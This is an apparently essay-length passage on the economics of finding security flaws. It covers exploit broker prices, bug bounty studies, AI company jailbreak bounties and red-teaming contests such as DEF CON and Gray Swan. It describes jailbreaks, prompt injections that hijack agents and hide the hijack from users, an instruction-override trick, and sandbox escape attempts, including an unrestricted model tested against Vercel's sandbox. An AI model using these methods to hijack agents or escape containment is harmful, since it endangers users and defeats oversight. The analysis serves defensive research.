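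Flaws that are expensive to find can also end up in the hands of people who could never have paid to find them. In *Coruna* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. In early 2025 a surveillance company's customer was using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Two of the exploits relied on flaws that Triangulation had also used. Kaspersky concluded that their code was an updated version of Triangulation's, according to The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Kit Reuses 2023 Triangulation Exploit Code in Recent Mass Attacks* (2026). Apple had already fixed the flaws by the time of the thefts, so the thieves depended on people who hadn't updated their phones.

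### How long private flaws stay private

The best figures on how long a typical flaw stays secret come from the research organisation RAND, which obtained the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed more than 200 of these exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reported that the median time to write a working exploit was 22 days, and that 40% of the flaws were still unknown to the public at the time of the study. Ablon and Bogart found no feature of a flaw that predicted whether it would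 stay secret for a long or short time.

They also estimated that another party independently finds about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile within a year. If this rediscovery rate is right, a government that reports a secret flaw to the vendor usually gives up its own use of the flaw without taking it away from any other attacker.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) soon arrived at a higher number. In *Taking Stock*, they measured the share of reported flaws in widely used software that more than one party had found. Their revised estimate is 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For these two products, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

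The two studies measured different kinds of flaws. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had reported so that vendors would fix them, in products that many researchers examine, often with similar tools. The group RAND studied kept its flaws for use, and it had good reason to prefer obscure ones because an exploit is worth little if somebody else is about to report it. The time available for rediscovery also differed, because a second person has little chance to report a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, whereas a stockpiled flaw remains open for years.

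A made-up example shows how much the choice of flaws alone can change the rediscovery rate, the share of one team's flaws that another team finds independently. In it, a program has 100 easy flaws and 1,000 hard ones, and all teams are equally skilled. In a year, each team has a 20% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding any given hard one. A team that reports everything it finds will report about 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. A second team will find about 4 of those 30, a rediscovery rate of 14%. If a spy agency keeps only hard flaws, the second team will find 1% of them. If the agency misjudges some and keeps one easy flaw for every four hard ones, the second team will find about 5%.

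Both published estimates are probably too low, because neither can count cases where the second finder kept quiet. If two governments hold the same flaw, RAND's method counts it as undiscovered. Even so, the low rate for stockpiled flaws suggests that ordinary testing will uncover little of what a state has found. In the example, a vendor could fix everything the second team reported in a year, and the agency would still have 95% of its collection.

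### What buyers pay for secrecy

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. Some publish price lists, which can be compared with the rewards Apple has offered for reporting flaws in its products.

| Period | Apple's top reward | Public broker offers for phone exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $200,000 | Zerodium: $1.5 million |
| 2019 | $1 million | Crowdfense: up to $3 million |
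| 2023–24 | $1 million | Operation Zero: up to $20 million; Crowdfense: up to $9 million |
| 2025–26 | $2 million | Advanced Security Solutions: up to $20 million; Crowdfense: $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-click attack |

Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, tripled its top offer between 2019 and 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The $5–7 million range comes from TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which compiled public price lists in early 2026. Franceschi-Bicchierai's *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* (2025) reported the latest of the very large offers, for tools that could break into any smartphone with a text message.

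The comparison is only rough for the earlier years, because Apple's $200,000 was for flaws in the code that starts up the phone, while brokers wanted complete attacks. Apple's $2 million reward, described in *Apple bug bounty program overhauled* (2025), is for complete zero-click attacks of the kind that spyware companies use, so the two columns now cover much the same thing. Bonuses, for example for defeating the phone's high-security mode, can take Apple's total above $5 million, which is close to Crowdfense's price but well short of $20 million.

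*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) sorts published figures by the quality of the evidence and treats the $20 million as an advertised offer, not a confirmed sale. One of its better-supported figures is $900,000 for Azimuth, the company that unlocked the iPhone of one of the 2015 San Bernardino attackers for the FBI. Brokers may also pay more than they advertise. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said its competitors probably did and hadn't updated their price lists.

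A criminal case has since revealed what Operation Zero paid. Peter Williams, an executive at the American exploit maker Trenchant, stole at least eight of his employer's tools and sold them to the Russian broker between 2022 and 2025. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* gives the prices in three of the contracts as about $240,000, $500,000 and $2 million. All his contracts together promised a little over $4 million. Williams estimated that the loss of at least two of the tools had cost Trenchant $35 million, so he was selling cheaply. Still, the sums are far below $20 million. The US government has sanctioned Operation Zero and Advance Security Solutions, an Emirati broker that apparently made the 2025 offer. It accuses the Emirati broker's operator of assisting Zelenyuk. The two largest public offers may therefore come from connected people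 and be weaker evidence of a general market price than they look.

Governments can outbid Apple because they use an exploit repeatedly, while Apple buys the same flaw only to fix it. NSO's standard price for European governments between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for hacking 15 devices at a time, according to The Jerusalem Post. Three such contracts would cover even Operation Zero's top price. Brokers' contracts also reflect the value of continued use. Williams was to receive part of his money only if the exploits kept working, so he had a direct interest in nobody else finding the flaws.

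At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, Apple's $2 million would pay for 20,000 hours of work and Crowdfense's $7 million for 70,000. Flaws that take between 20,000 and 70,000 hours to find and exploit would then reach governments but never Apple. Real sellers also care about the law, their reputation and where the exploit ends up, and how strongly they respond to a higher reward would have to be measured. These prices may also change. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes a heated debate in the trade about how a glut of AI-generated vulnerabilities will affect the market.

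### One engineer and half a second

The XZ Utils case doesn't fit easily with the idea that the side with more at stake and more to spend will win. XZ Utils is a free compression tool included in most Linux systems, and a single volunteer had maintained it for years. In 2021 someone began contributing to it under the name Jia Tan. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to many servers.

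Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, announced that he had found the backdoor. He had been timing a database on a test machine and noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than expected. The backdoor had reached only test versions of Linux and a few versions that take new software immediately. Nobody has identified Jia Tan, but more than two years of patient, competent work with no income from it suggests that a state was responsible. Freund found the backdoor by accident, and needed only curiosity and perhaps a few days.

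The xz backdoor is weaker evidence against the importance of resources than it first appears. Jia Tan's group planted a flaw rather than searching for one, and a planted flaw is easier to detect than an old mistake in forgotten code because it has to do something unusual when it runs. Freund was also an unusual bystander, since few people would notice a half-second delay and fewer would trace it to a compression tool. But the case does show that an observation that takes very little effort can defeat a large investment, and that defenders benefit when many competent people look at a system for their own reasons.

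Many of the most damaging breaches involved no secret flaw. In 2017 intruders stole data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in its web software for which a fix had been available for two months. American prosecutors later charged four members of the Chinese military. If the charges are right, a state that could have afforded zero-days used a publicly known flaw. Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, told a conference in 2016 that other ways in were usually easier and less risky than zero-days.

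This fits Allodi and colleagues' finding that attackers avoid developing new attacks while old ones still work. A rich attacker can find flaws that others can't, but needs them only against targets that easier methods can't breach. A government that wants to read an activist's fully updated iPhone has to buy an exploit like FORCEDENTRY. Spending the same money on attacking Equifax would have been a waste, because easier methods were enough.

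### Which lessons carry over to AI models

Much of an AI system is ordinary software: the app, the servers and the tools an agent uses. Everything above applies to these parts unchanged. The lessons apply only partly to the trained model, which is a different kind of object.

The gap between public and private knowledge probably carries over to AI. Many more people study AI models today than studied ciphers in 1974, so a secret method is unlikely to last 16 years. Even so, a six-month lead could cover most of the time a model is in use, because developers replace their models so often. A flaw in one such model can't last RAND's 6.9 years, but a general technique may keep working on its successors, as some of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalogue did on Fable 5.

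AI vulnerabilities found in secret could also spread more easily than those in ordinary software. The criminals who used Coruna needed a large, well-built kit, while a jailbreak may be a page of text that anyone can copy.

AI models can't be repaired the way ordinary software can. Apple could fix FORCEDENTRY within a week because the flaw was in a particular piece of code. A trained model has no equivalent code to patch, so a developer who learns of a jailbreak has to train the model further or add a filter, then test whether reworded versions still work. These fixes can leave the underlying weakness in place, but they can also block many jailbreaks that nobody has tried yet.

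This makes rediscovery hard even to define. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates because two reports can point to the same mistake in the same code. But two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit one weakness or two, and nobody can tell which by inspecting the model. Until researchers agree on when two jailbreaks are the same, they can't say whether a tester's finds overlap with an attacker's by 5% or 50%.

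Developers who run their models on their own servers have two advantages over Apple. A new filter protects every user at once, whereas Coruna kept working on phones whose owners hadn't updated them. Developers can also watch for attackers searching for vulnerabilities. NSO could test its exploits on its own phones without Apple noticing, but anyone probing a hosted model has to send each attempt to the developer, who may spot the pattern and close the account. Developers have neither advantage with models that anyone can download, or against an attacker who has stolen a copy and can search in private.

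## Does paying more bring out different flaws?

In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. It had hardly changed its rewards since 2013, and the large competing programmes apparently did not change theirs for the rest of 2024. The increase therefore provides the best available measurement of how bug hunters respond to money. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, the old top reward paid for about 310 hours of work and the new one for about 1,010. If the simple model of search costs is right, bug hunters should have started reporting flaws that take between 310 and 1,010 hours to find.

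Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google Research, studied this in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* using Google's internal records. They counted 957 separate vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. They counted a bug once even if several people reported it, and excluded reports that led to no vulnerability. For comparison, they used 367 bugs from 199 people in two other Google programmes that kept their published rewards the same.

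### Where the extra money had an effect

The number of bugs found rose from 35.4 to 48.3 a month, or about 37%, compared with a rise of 11% in the comparison programmes. The higher rewards may not have caused this. The researchers fitted one trend line to the months before the change and another to the months after, then estimated how far the count jumped in July 2024. Their best estimate is 10 bugs a month, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which had made up about 40% of the total, the overall increase disappeared. Google had launched a separate programme for those products in October 2024, and the publicity may have brought in some of the extra reports.

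The response to higher payments varied a lot between kinds of bug. Economists measure this response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in the number of bugs found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means that paying 10% more brings 10% more bugs. For bugs of high or critical severity, the average payment rose by 230% and the number found rose by 55%, so the elasticity is 55/230, or 0.24.

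| Kind of bug | Found per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 → 3.3 | more than doubled | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

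A bug's tier depends on which product it is in, and the top tier covers the products where a flaw would do the most damage to Google and its users. Severity depends on what an attacker could do with the bug, so a severe bug in an unimportant product can be in a low tier. Google's reviewers mark exceptionally good reports as "high merit."

The elasticity of 7.24 is based on very few bugs. The study's other figures imply about six top-tier finds in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after, which is why the interval is so wide, from 2 to 32. A jump of this size is unlikely to be chance, so higher rewards probably brought in more top-tier bugs, but this is not a reason to expect sevenfold returns elsewhere. Google also redrew the product groups in its reward table when it raised the rewards, so some of the increase may come from how reviewers sorted the bugs. For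 high-merit bugs, the elasticity's interval includes values well below 1.

These results suggest that higher payments changed where people looked more than how serious their finds were. The share of bugs found in ordinary Google products, the third of the four main tiers, fell by about half, while the shares in the two tiers above it rose. Payments for severe bugs more than tripled, but this had only a weak effect on the discovery of severe bugs in general.

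Google's monthly payments, estimated by multiplying the number of bugs found by the average payment, rose from about $53,000 before the reward increase to $202,000 after it. If the higher rewards caused the whole rise of 13 bugs a month, each additional bug cost about $11,500. This is nearly three times the new average payment, because Google also paid more for the bugs it would have received anyway. The additional bugs could still be a bargain if they include ones that an exploit broker would have bought for far more.

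### Professionals and people who stumble on bugs

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after rewards increased. But a small group of them were unusually productive, and none of that group had moved over from Google's other programmes. Existing participants also found a larger share of the top-tier and high-merit bugs than before.

Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing bug hunters into two types. "Incidental" researchers come across a bug while using a product. The reward has to be large enough to make writing up the bug worthwhile, but raising it further makes little difference to them. "Professional" researchers earn a significant part of their income from bugs and choose their targets accordingly. Most participants are incidental, so a reward that attracts a few more professionals hardly changes the total number of participants.

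The explanation fits the data, but the researchers inferred the two types from patterns of reporting and had no information on how anyone earned a living. They also couldn't tell where the productive newcomers came from. If the newcomers had been hunting bugs for other companies, Google drew some of its added skilled searching away from those companies, and the worldwide total grew by less than Google's did.

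In late 2025 top-tier and high-merit finds tapered off. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find after people reported so many in late 2024. This would fit the earlier result that each further flaw costs more to find, and it would mean that the elasticities describe a one-time rise in reports of bugs that professionals could always have found but hadn't pursued. But by late 2025 AI tools had changed how people hunted bugs and other companies had raised their rewards, and either change could also explain the decline.

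The study can't show whether Google's own engineers would have found the same bugs a few months later. It also covers only people who report to Google. Someone who would rather sell a flaw to a broker for $1 million may not have noticed the change.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies now run several kinds of bounty. The figures for past offers, for OpenAI's biology bounty and for Google come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an online essay that argues for broader programmes.

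| Programme | Pays for | Rewards | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Up to $15,000 | Selected participants |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks for weapons of mass destruction | Up to $25,000 | Selected participants, for about a week |
| Anthropic, current | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts |
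| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evaded account bans | From $250 | Anyone may apply |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks that answer all five test questions | $25,000 | Experienced applicants, for about three months |
| Google's AI bounty | Hijacked assistants, data leaks, stolen models | Up to $20,000 | The public |
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws in the company's software | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | The public |

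Anthropic's top offer more than doubled in two years, but its rewards are a poor basis for repeating the Google study because the subject, duration and safeguards changed each time, and Anthropic hasn't published how many people claimed each reward. If fewer people claimed the $35,000 reward than the $15,000 one, this could mean that money doesn't matter or that the safeguards had become three times as hard to break.

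A larger reward also justifies only as much searching as the hunter's expected payout covers. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays on a sliding scale, at its own discretion, based on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. A hunter with a 30% chance of earning half the $35,000 maximum should expect $5,250, which covers about 52 hours of work at $100 an hour, compared with 350 hours for the full amount. Anthropic does lower hunters' costs by giving them free access to its latest model and that model's safeguards.

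The largest sums go to ordinary software flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Critical flaws in products such as ChatGPT now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum for exceptional ones remains $100,000, which bonuses for good reports and loyal hunters can raise to $172,000. OpenAI is paying the difference to people who received a reward in the 30 days before the announcement, which may persuade hunters that the company treats them fairly.

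OpenAI's increase will be harder to study than Google's was. If reports rise in 2027, the cause could be the higher rewards, better AI tools for finding flaws, or new products with more flaws. Comparing products whose rewards rose by different amounts might separate these causes, if OpenAI releases the data.

### Flaws that vendors leave out

OpenAI's safety bounty (2026) excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on particular dangers. Google doesn't pay for them either. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote Google as saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI has argued that such problems don't suit a bounty because no single fix removes them.

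Google's argument about fixes is partly right, because a company that pays for every jailbreak without being able to remove the cause could pay for hundreds of variations on one weakness. Anthropic avoids much of this by paying only for new, universal jailbreaks. Google's other argument is weaker, because the person who types in a jailbreak is usually not the one harmed by it. If a jailbreak helps someone build a weapon, the victims may never have used the product.

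Piao and colleagues' survey of AI vendors shows how common these exclusions are. The table counts how many of the 48 policies that mention AI vulnerabilities explicitly include or exclude each of several main types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting around permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
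| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

These percentages come from small samples. The 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks, for example, means three of 11 policies, so two more vendors could change it considerably. But vendors fairly consistently invite reports of flaws that hurt their customers or let someone steal their model, and they are much less keen to hear about output that harms other people.

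Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of the same severity, and four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI vulnerability than for its most serious ordinary flaw.

The problems these policies cover differ greatly from those in real incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of 320 incidents involving the same vendors, but only 5% of vendors accept reports of such problems. Model theft and deceptive inputs each made up less than 10% of the incidents, but several large vendors gave them considerable attention. More than half of the several hundred academic papers in the comparison were about technical attacks of this kind.

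This comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. The incident database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it contains many embarrassing chatbot answers and few thefts that companies kept quiet. Vendors may also handle harmful output through internal teams or ordinary complaint forms. Nobody needs a bounty to discover that a chatbot makes things up, since any user can find an example within minutes. Excluding serious jailbreaks from bounties matters more, because finding one may take weeks of work that no one will pay for.

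### How often a flaw must work, and who may report it

OpenAI's safety bounty requires that a prompt injection hijack the victim's agent at least 50% of the time. This could exclude a dangerous flaw. If 1,000 agents read an injection that works 10% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack 100 of them. The essay on safety bounties calls the threshold far too high, noting that a terrorist group needs a jailbreak to work only once.

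But a company has to check each report. A reviewer needs seven attempts to have a 99% chance of seeing a flaw that works half the time, and 459 attempts to have the same chance of seeing one that works 1% of the time. A low reliability threshold would make reviewing much more work, especially when many of the reports are wrong. As a compromise, the threshold could fall as the possible harm rises. OpenAI already does something like this. According to the essay, its detailed rules accept a less reliable attack if the impact is high and the researcher can show that it wasn't a fluke.

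Bounties for dangerous jailbreaks are mostly closed to the public. The confidentiality agreement for Anthropic's programme covers the jailbreaks, the test questions and details of the safeguards, though participants may say that they are in the programme. OpenAI's biology bounty accepts only people with experience in security, biology or testing AI models.

There are good reasons to keep these programmes closed. A list of questions about biological weapons, along with a method that gets a model to answer them, shouldn't be public. Closed programmes also keep out bad reports, which have become a serious burden. GitHub split its bounty into public and private parts after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

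How much a closed bounty misses depends on who finds the flaws. In Google's programme, most participants found flaws incidentally, but a few professionals contributed a large part of the best finds. A closed AI bounty can lose relatively little if it keeps the professionals it already knows. But it may reject a talented newcomer with no track record, and it gives no reward to an ordinary user who comes across a jailbreak by chance. Anthropic partly addressed this in May 2025 by opening a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks, though it didn't promise to pay for them.

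### Thousands of hours against one set of safeguards

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of an AI bounty. These are separate models that screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers. Anthropic trains them using a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

In the bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, but nobody produced one. If the participants' hours were all equally productive, the rule used earlier gives 95% confidence that finding one would take more than 1,000 hours on average. However, the prototype refused many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Anthropic changed it before using it more widely.

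In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the revised version, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got past all eight levels of the challenge. One used a universal jailbreak, one used something close to it, and two combined several narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent. At that rate, many participants must have taken part for fun, reputation or the hope of winning.

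The public attacked different safeguards, which refused fewer harmless requests, and spent more total effort, so the results don't show that opening the test to everyone found what selected participants had missed. Even if both sets of safeguards had been equally strong, this difference in results wouldn't be surprising, because if a universal jailbreak took 3,700 hours to find on average, a 3,000-hour search would fail 44% of the time.

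Anthropic introduced a successor in January 2026 that is cheaper to run and judges each answer together with the request that produced it. In about 1,700 hours of testing, people found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. This is a weaker test than the first one. If the successor were no better than the version the public broke in 2025, 1,700 hours would still end without a universal jailbreak about 63% of the time. This result alone therefore doesn't show that the successor is better, though other evidence may. The same applies to the 1,000-hour bounty on Claude Fable 5.

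### A million dollars for two weeks

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and AI applications, sells a "sandbox" in which AI agents can run untrusted code without reaching other customers' data. From August 18 to September 1, 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of it. The largest reward for a single report was $50,000, for reading or changing another customer's data. Participants had to demonstrate a working attack on a real sandbox, so a flaw they had only spotted by reading code earned nothing.

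The most important report came from Paulos Yibelo's team at the security company pwn.ai. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the challenge prompted the team to look, and that within three days it had found a flaw in the networking code of Linux, the operating system underneath the sandbox. The flaw was the only critical finding in Vercel's final tally. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) puts the reported payment at $50,000, the maximum.

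The flaw let someone inside one of Vercel's live sandboxes read the host machine's memory. The team took over the host completely only in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). The flaw also affected other companies, and Vercel helped warn them.

The bounty uncovered a serious zero-day in code that many companies depend on. But this doesn't prove that the size of the reward was decisive. Vercel also offered publicity, a clear target and permission to attack it, and Yibelo's company sells security testing, so the discovery is good advertising. A $10,000 maximum might have been enough for this team, though perhaps not for others.

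Vercel ran an earlier challenge after the discovery of React2Shell, a severe flaw in widely used web software. The company asked researchers to get attacks past the firewall protecting its customers. It offered $50,000 for each distinct method, according to Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses*. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* reports that 116 researchers took part, that the company paid out over $1 million, and that it made 20 improvements to the firewall within 48 hours.

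The top payment was the same in both challenges, but the firewall challenge produced 20 methods and the sandbox challenge only one critical finding. The sandbox was probably much harder to break. When rewards are equal, the number of claims is therefore some evidence of how hard a target is to break, as long as the groups of searchers are roughly comparable.

### When nobody claims the reward

Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had an AI model without safeguards try to escape the sandbox. It examined the system in detail and built tools for testing it, but didn't get out. The Linux flaw was presumably already there, and Yibelo's team later took three days to find it.

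A flaw leads to a paid claim only if someone searches hard enough to find it, that person reports it to the company, the rules cover it, and the company accepts the report. Suppose that, for a flaw that exists, the chances of passing these steps are 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%. The chance of a paid claim is then about 19%. Someone who was 90% sure that the system had such a flaw should still be 88% sure after hearing that nobody had claimed the reward. If the rules exclude the flaw, the chance of a paid claim is zero, so the lack of one is no evidence of whether the flaw exists. Google's bounty excludes jailbreaks, so even ten years without a payment for one would not be evidence that its models resist them.

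OpenAI's safety bounty shows how hard it is to interpret a small number of claims. The essay on safety bounties says that the programme had rewarded only six flaws and that the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the programme's minimum. But the essay dates the programme to July 2025, while OpenAI announced its launch in March 2026, so these figures may cover a different period or an earlier version.

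The essay's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already robust, but also suggests that too few people know about the bounty or that OpenAI rejects reports to save money. Low rewards could also explain it. At $100 an hour, a $250 reward pays for two and a half hours of work. If hunters expect to receive about that much, professionals will go elsewhere, and the programme will mostly receive reports of flaws that people found by accident. OpenAI could partly settle this by publishing how many reports it received and why it rejected the ones it did.

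Sometimes a searcher finds a flaw but still can't claim the prize. At Pwn2Own, a contest in which people attack popular products on stage, one entrant tried to break into Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) records that he couldn't get his attack to work in the time allowed. He may well have found a real flaw and just needed more time.

In other cases, a prize stays unclaimed even though everyone knows the target has flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* describes a challenge to attack a server that was missing security updates. A hacker eventually broke in and took the money. Until then, the unclaimed prize showed only that nobody had put in enough work to collect it.

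A bounty's end date is as arbitrary as its price. Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the startup AIR published a different flaw in the same sandbox six weeks after Vercel's challenge closed. The flaw could let an agent send data to places its owner hadn't approved. If AIR found it after the deadline, two weeks and $1 million hadn't been enough to uncover it.

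An unclaimed bounty is more informative when the company publishes how many people searched and for how long. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, so outsiders can work out that after 3,000 hours of failed attempts, an easy universal jailbreak is unlikely, but one that takes 5,000 hours to find could well exist. This reasoning applies only to people willing to search for up to $15,000 and then tell Anthropic what they found.

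## What do volunteers and contest players find, and what do they miss?

Most contests pay their players far less per hour than a successful bounty hunter earns. The first large AI contest was in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where 2,244 people tried to make eight chatbots misbehave, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sessions lasted 50 minutes, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, and the three top scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. Kasten's *AI needs wizards* reports an official estimate that the event doubled the number of people who had ever red-teamed an AI model, meaning attacked one to test it.

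The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or describe a landmark that doesn't exist. Players submitted 6,384 supposed failures, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. If each player had one session, they spent about 1,870 hours in total, or 42 minutes for each accepted failure. That averages only about 11 hours for each combination of the 21 challenges and eight models. By comparison, the public spent about 3,700 hours testing a single set of Anthropic's safeguards in 2025.

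Players also preferred some challenges to others. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations. The least popular one, about models that treat groups inconsistently because their makers overcorrected for bias, drew 191.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates from the organisers' later report. Judges accepted 76% of submissions that showed bad arithmetic and 61% of those with invented geography, but only 20% of those in which a model excused human rights violations. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick at the time, failed in all 580 attempts. Players did much better with questions that contained a false claim, which the models often accepted and elaborated on.

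OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the challenge report's summary, which warns that innocent people may accidentally lead a model into telling them what they want to hear. Criminals would have little use for most of these flaws, but developers should want to know about them. The challenge's success rates are a poor guide to the products of the time, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training.

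### How the rules direct the search

Kasten, who took part, advised starting by simply asking the model for the forbidden thing, which worked surprisingly often. This is a sensible way to use a 50-minute session, because someone who spends it all on one difficult idea may well finish with no points.

In 15 of 20 challenges, conversations accepted as successful had fewer turns than rejected ones, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by one of the organisers. This may partly be because players stopped as soon as they succeeded. The organiser suggests limiting turns in easier challenges, so that players try many different openings instead of persisting in one long conversation.

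Contest players earn points only for model failures that judges can recognise. One player got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed about whether this counted. At a trial event, the organiser lacked the cultural background to grade several entries. Players who want points have good reason to avoid such cases, even though a subtle bias may do more harm than an arithmetic error.

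The 2024 event at DEF CON paid cash for flaws that contradicted a model's published documentation or were missing from it. Two players' accounts show how quickly people responded when the organisers changed the rules overnight. Farley's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* describes sending in six quick reports on the first day. The organisers then stopped paying for the easiest class of jailbreak and offered $500 for better-documented flaws. Farley stayed up until 3 a.m., running 20 prompts 25 times each, and eventually earned $2,350. Another report earned nothing because there was no time left to work out the statistics.

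CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes how the winner of the prize for best single submission began with a jailbreak that used Japanese and Korean. The organisers then required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading other languages, so the player turned to legal advice and showed that the model would summarise laws that didn't exist. The rule gave contestants no reason to look for jailbreaks in other languages, though an attacker could still have used them.

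A third player misunderstood the rules and concentrated on finding a universal jailbreak. In AI Village's *A series of firsts!*, the player regrets not looking for the easier flaws that the organisers wanted. A criminal would probably also have looked for a universal jailbreak, but the contest rewarded other work.

### Two million attacks on AI agents

Since 2024 the AI security company Gray Swan has run contests on a website called the Arena. In spring 2025 it held one in which players attacked AI agents, sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the tasks. In one, players had to make a medical clerk agent disclose another patient's records, and in another, make a sales agent charge $350 for insulin that could legally sell for at most $35. Players could attack through the chat or by prompt injection.

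*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor contest that allowed only prompt injections. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it from the user.

| | 2025 contest | Successor, published in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
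| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 (3.4%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per player | About $86 | About $86 |

In the first contest, players got every model to break every kind of rule they were asked to attack. In the second, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody succeeded against Opus in 24 of the 37 main scenarios.

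There were far more successful attacks than flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but players could still reuse a template by changing a few words. One template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Further flaws usually take more effort to find, but here nobody fixed the old ones, so a player who found a weakness could use it again.

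Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak to strong. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. The 2025 contest showed a similar pattern.

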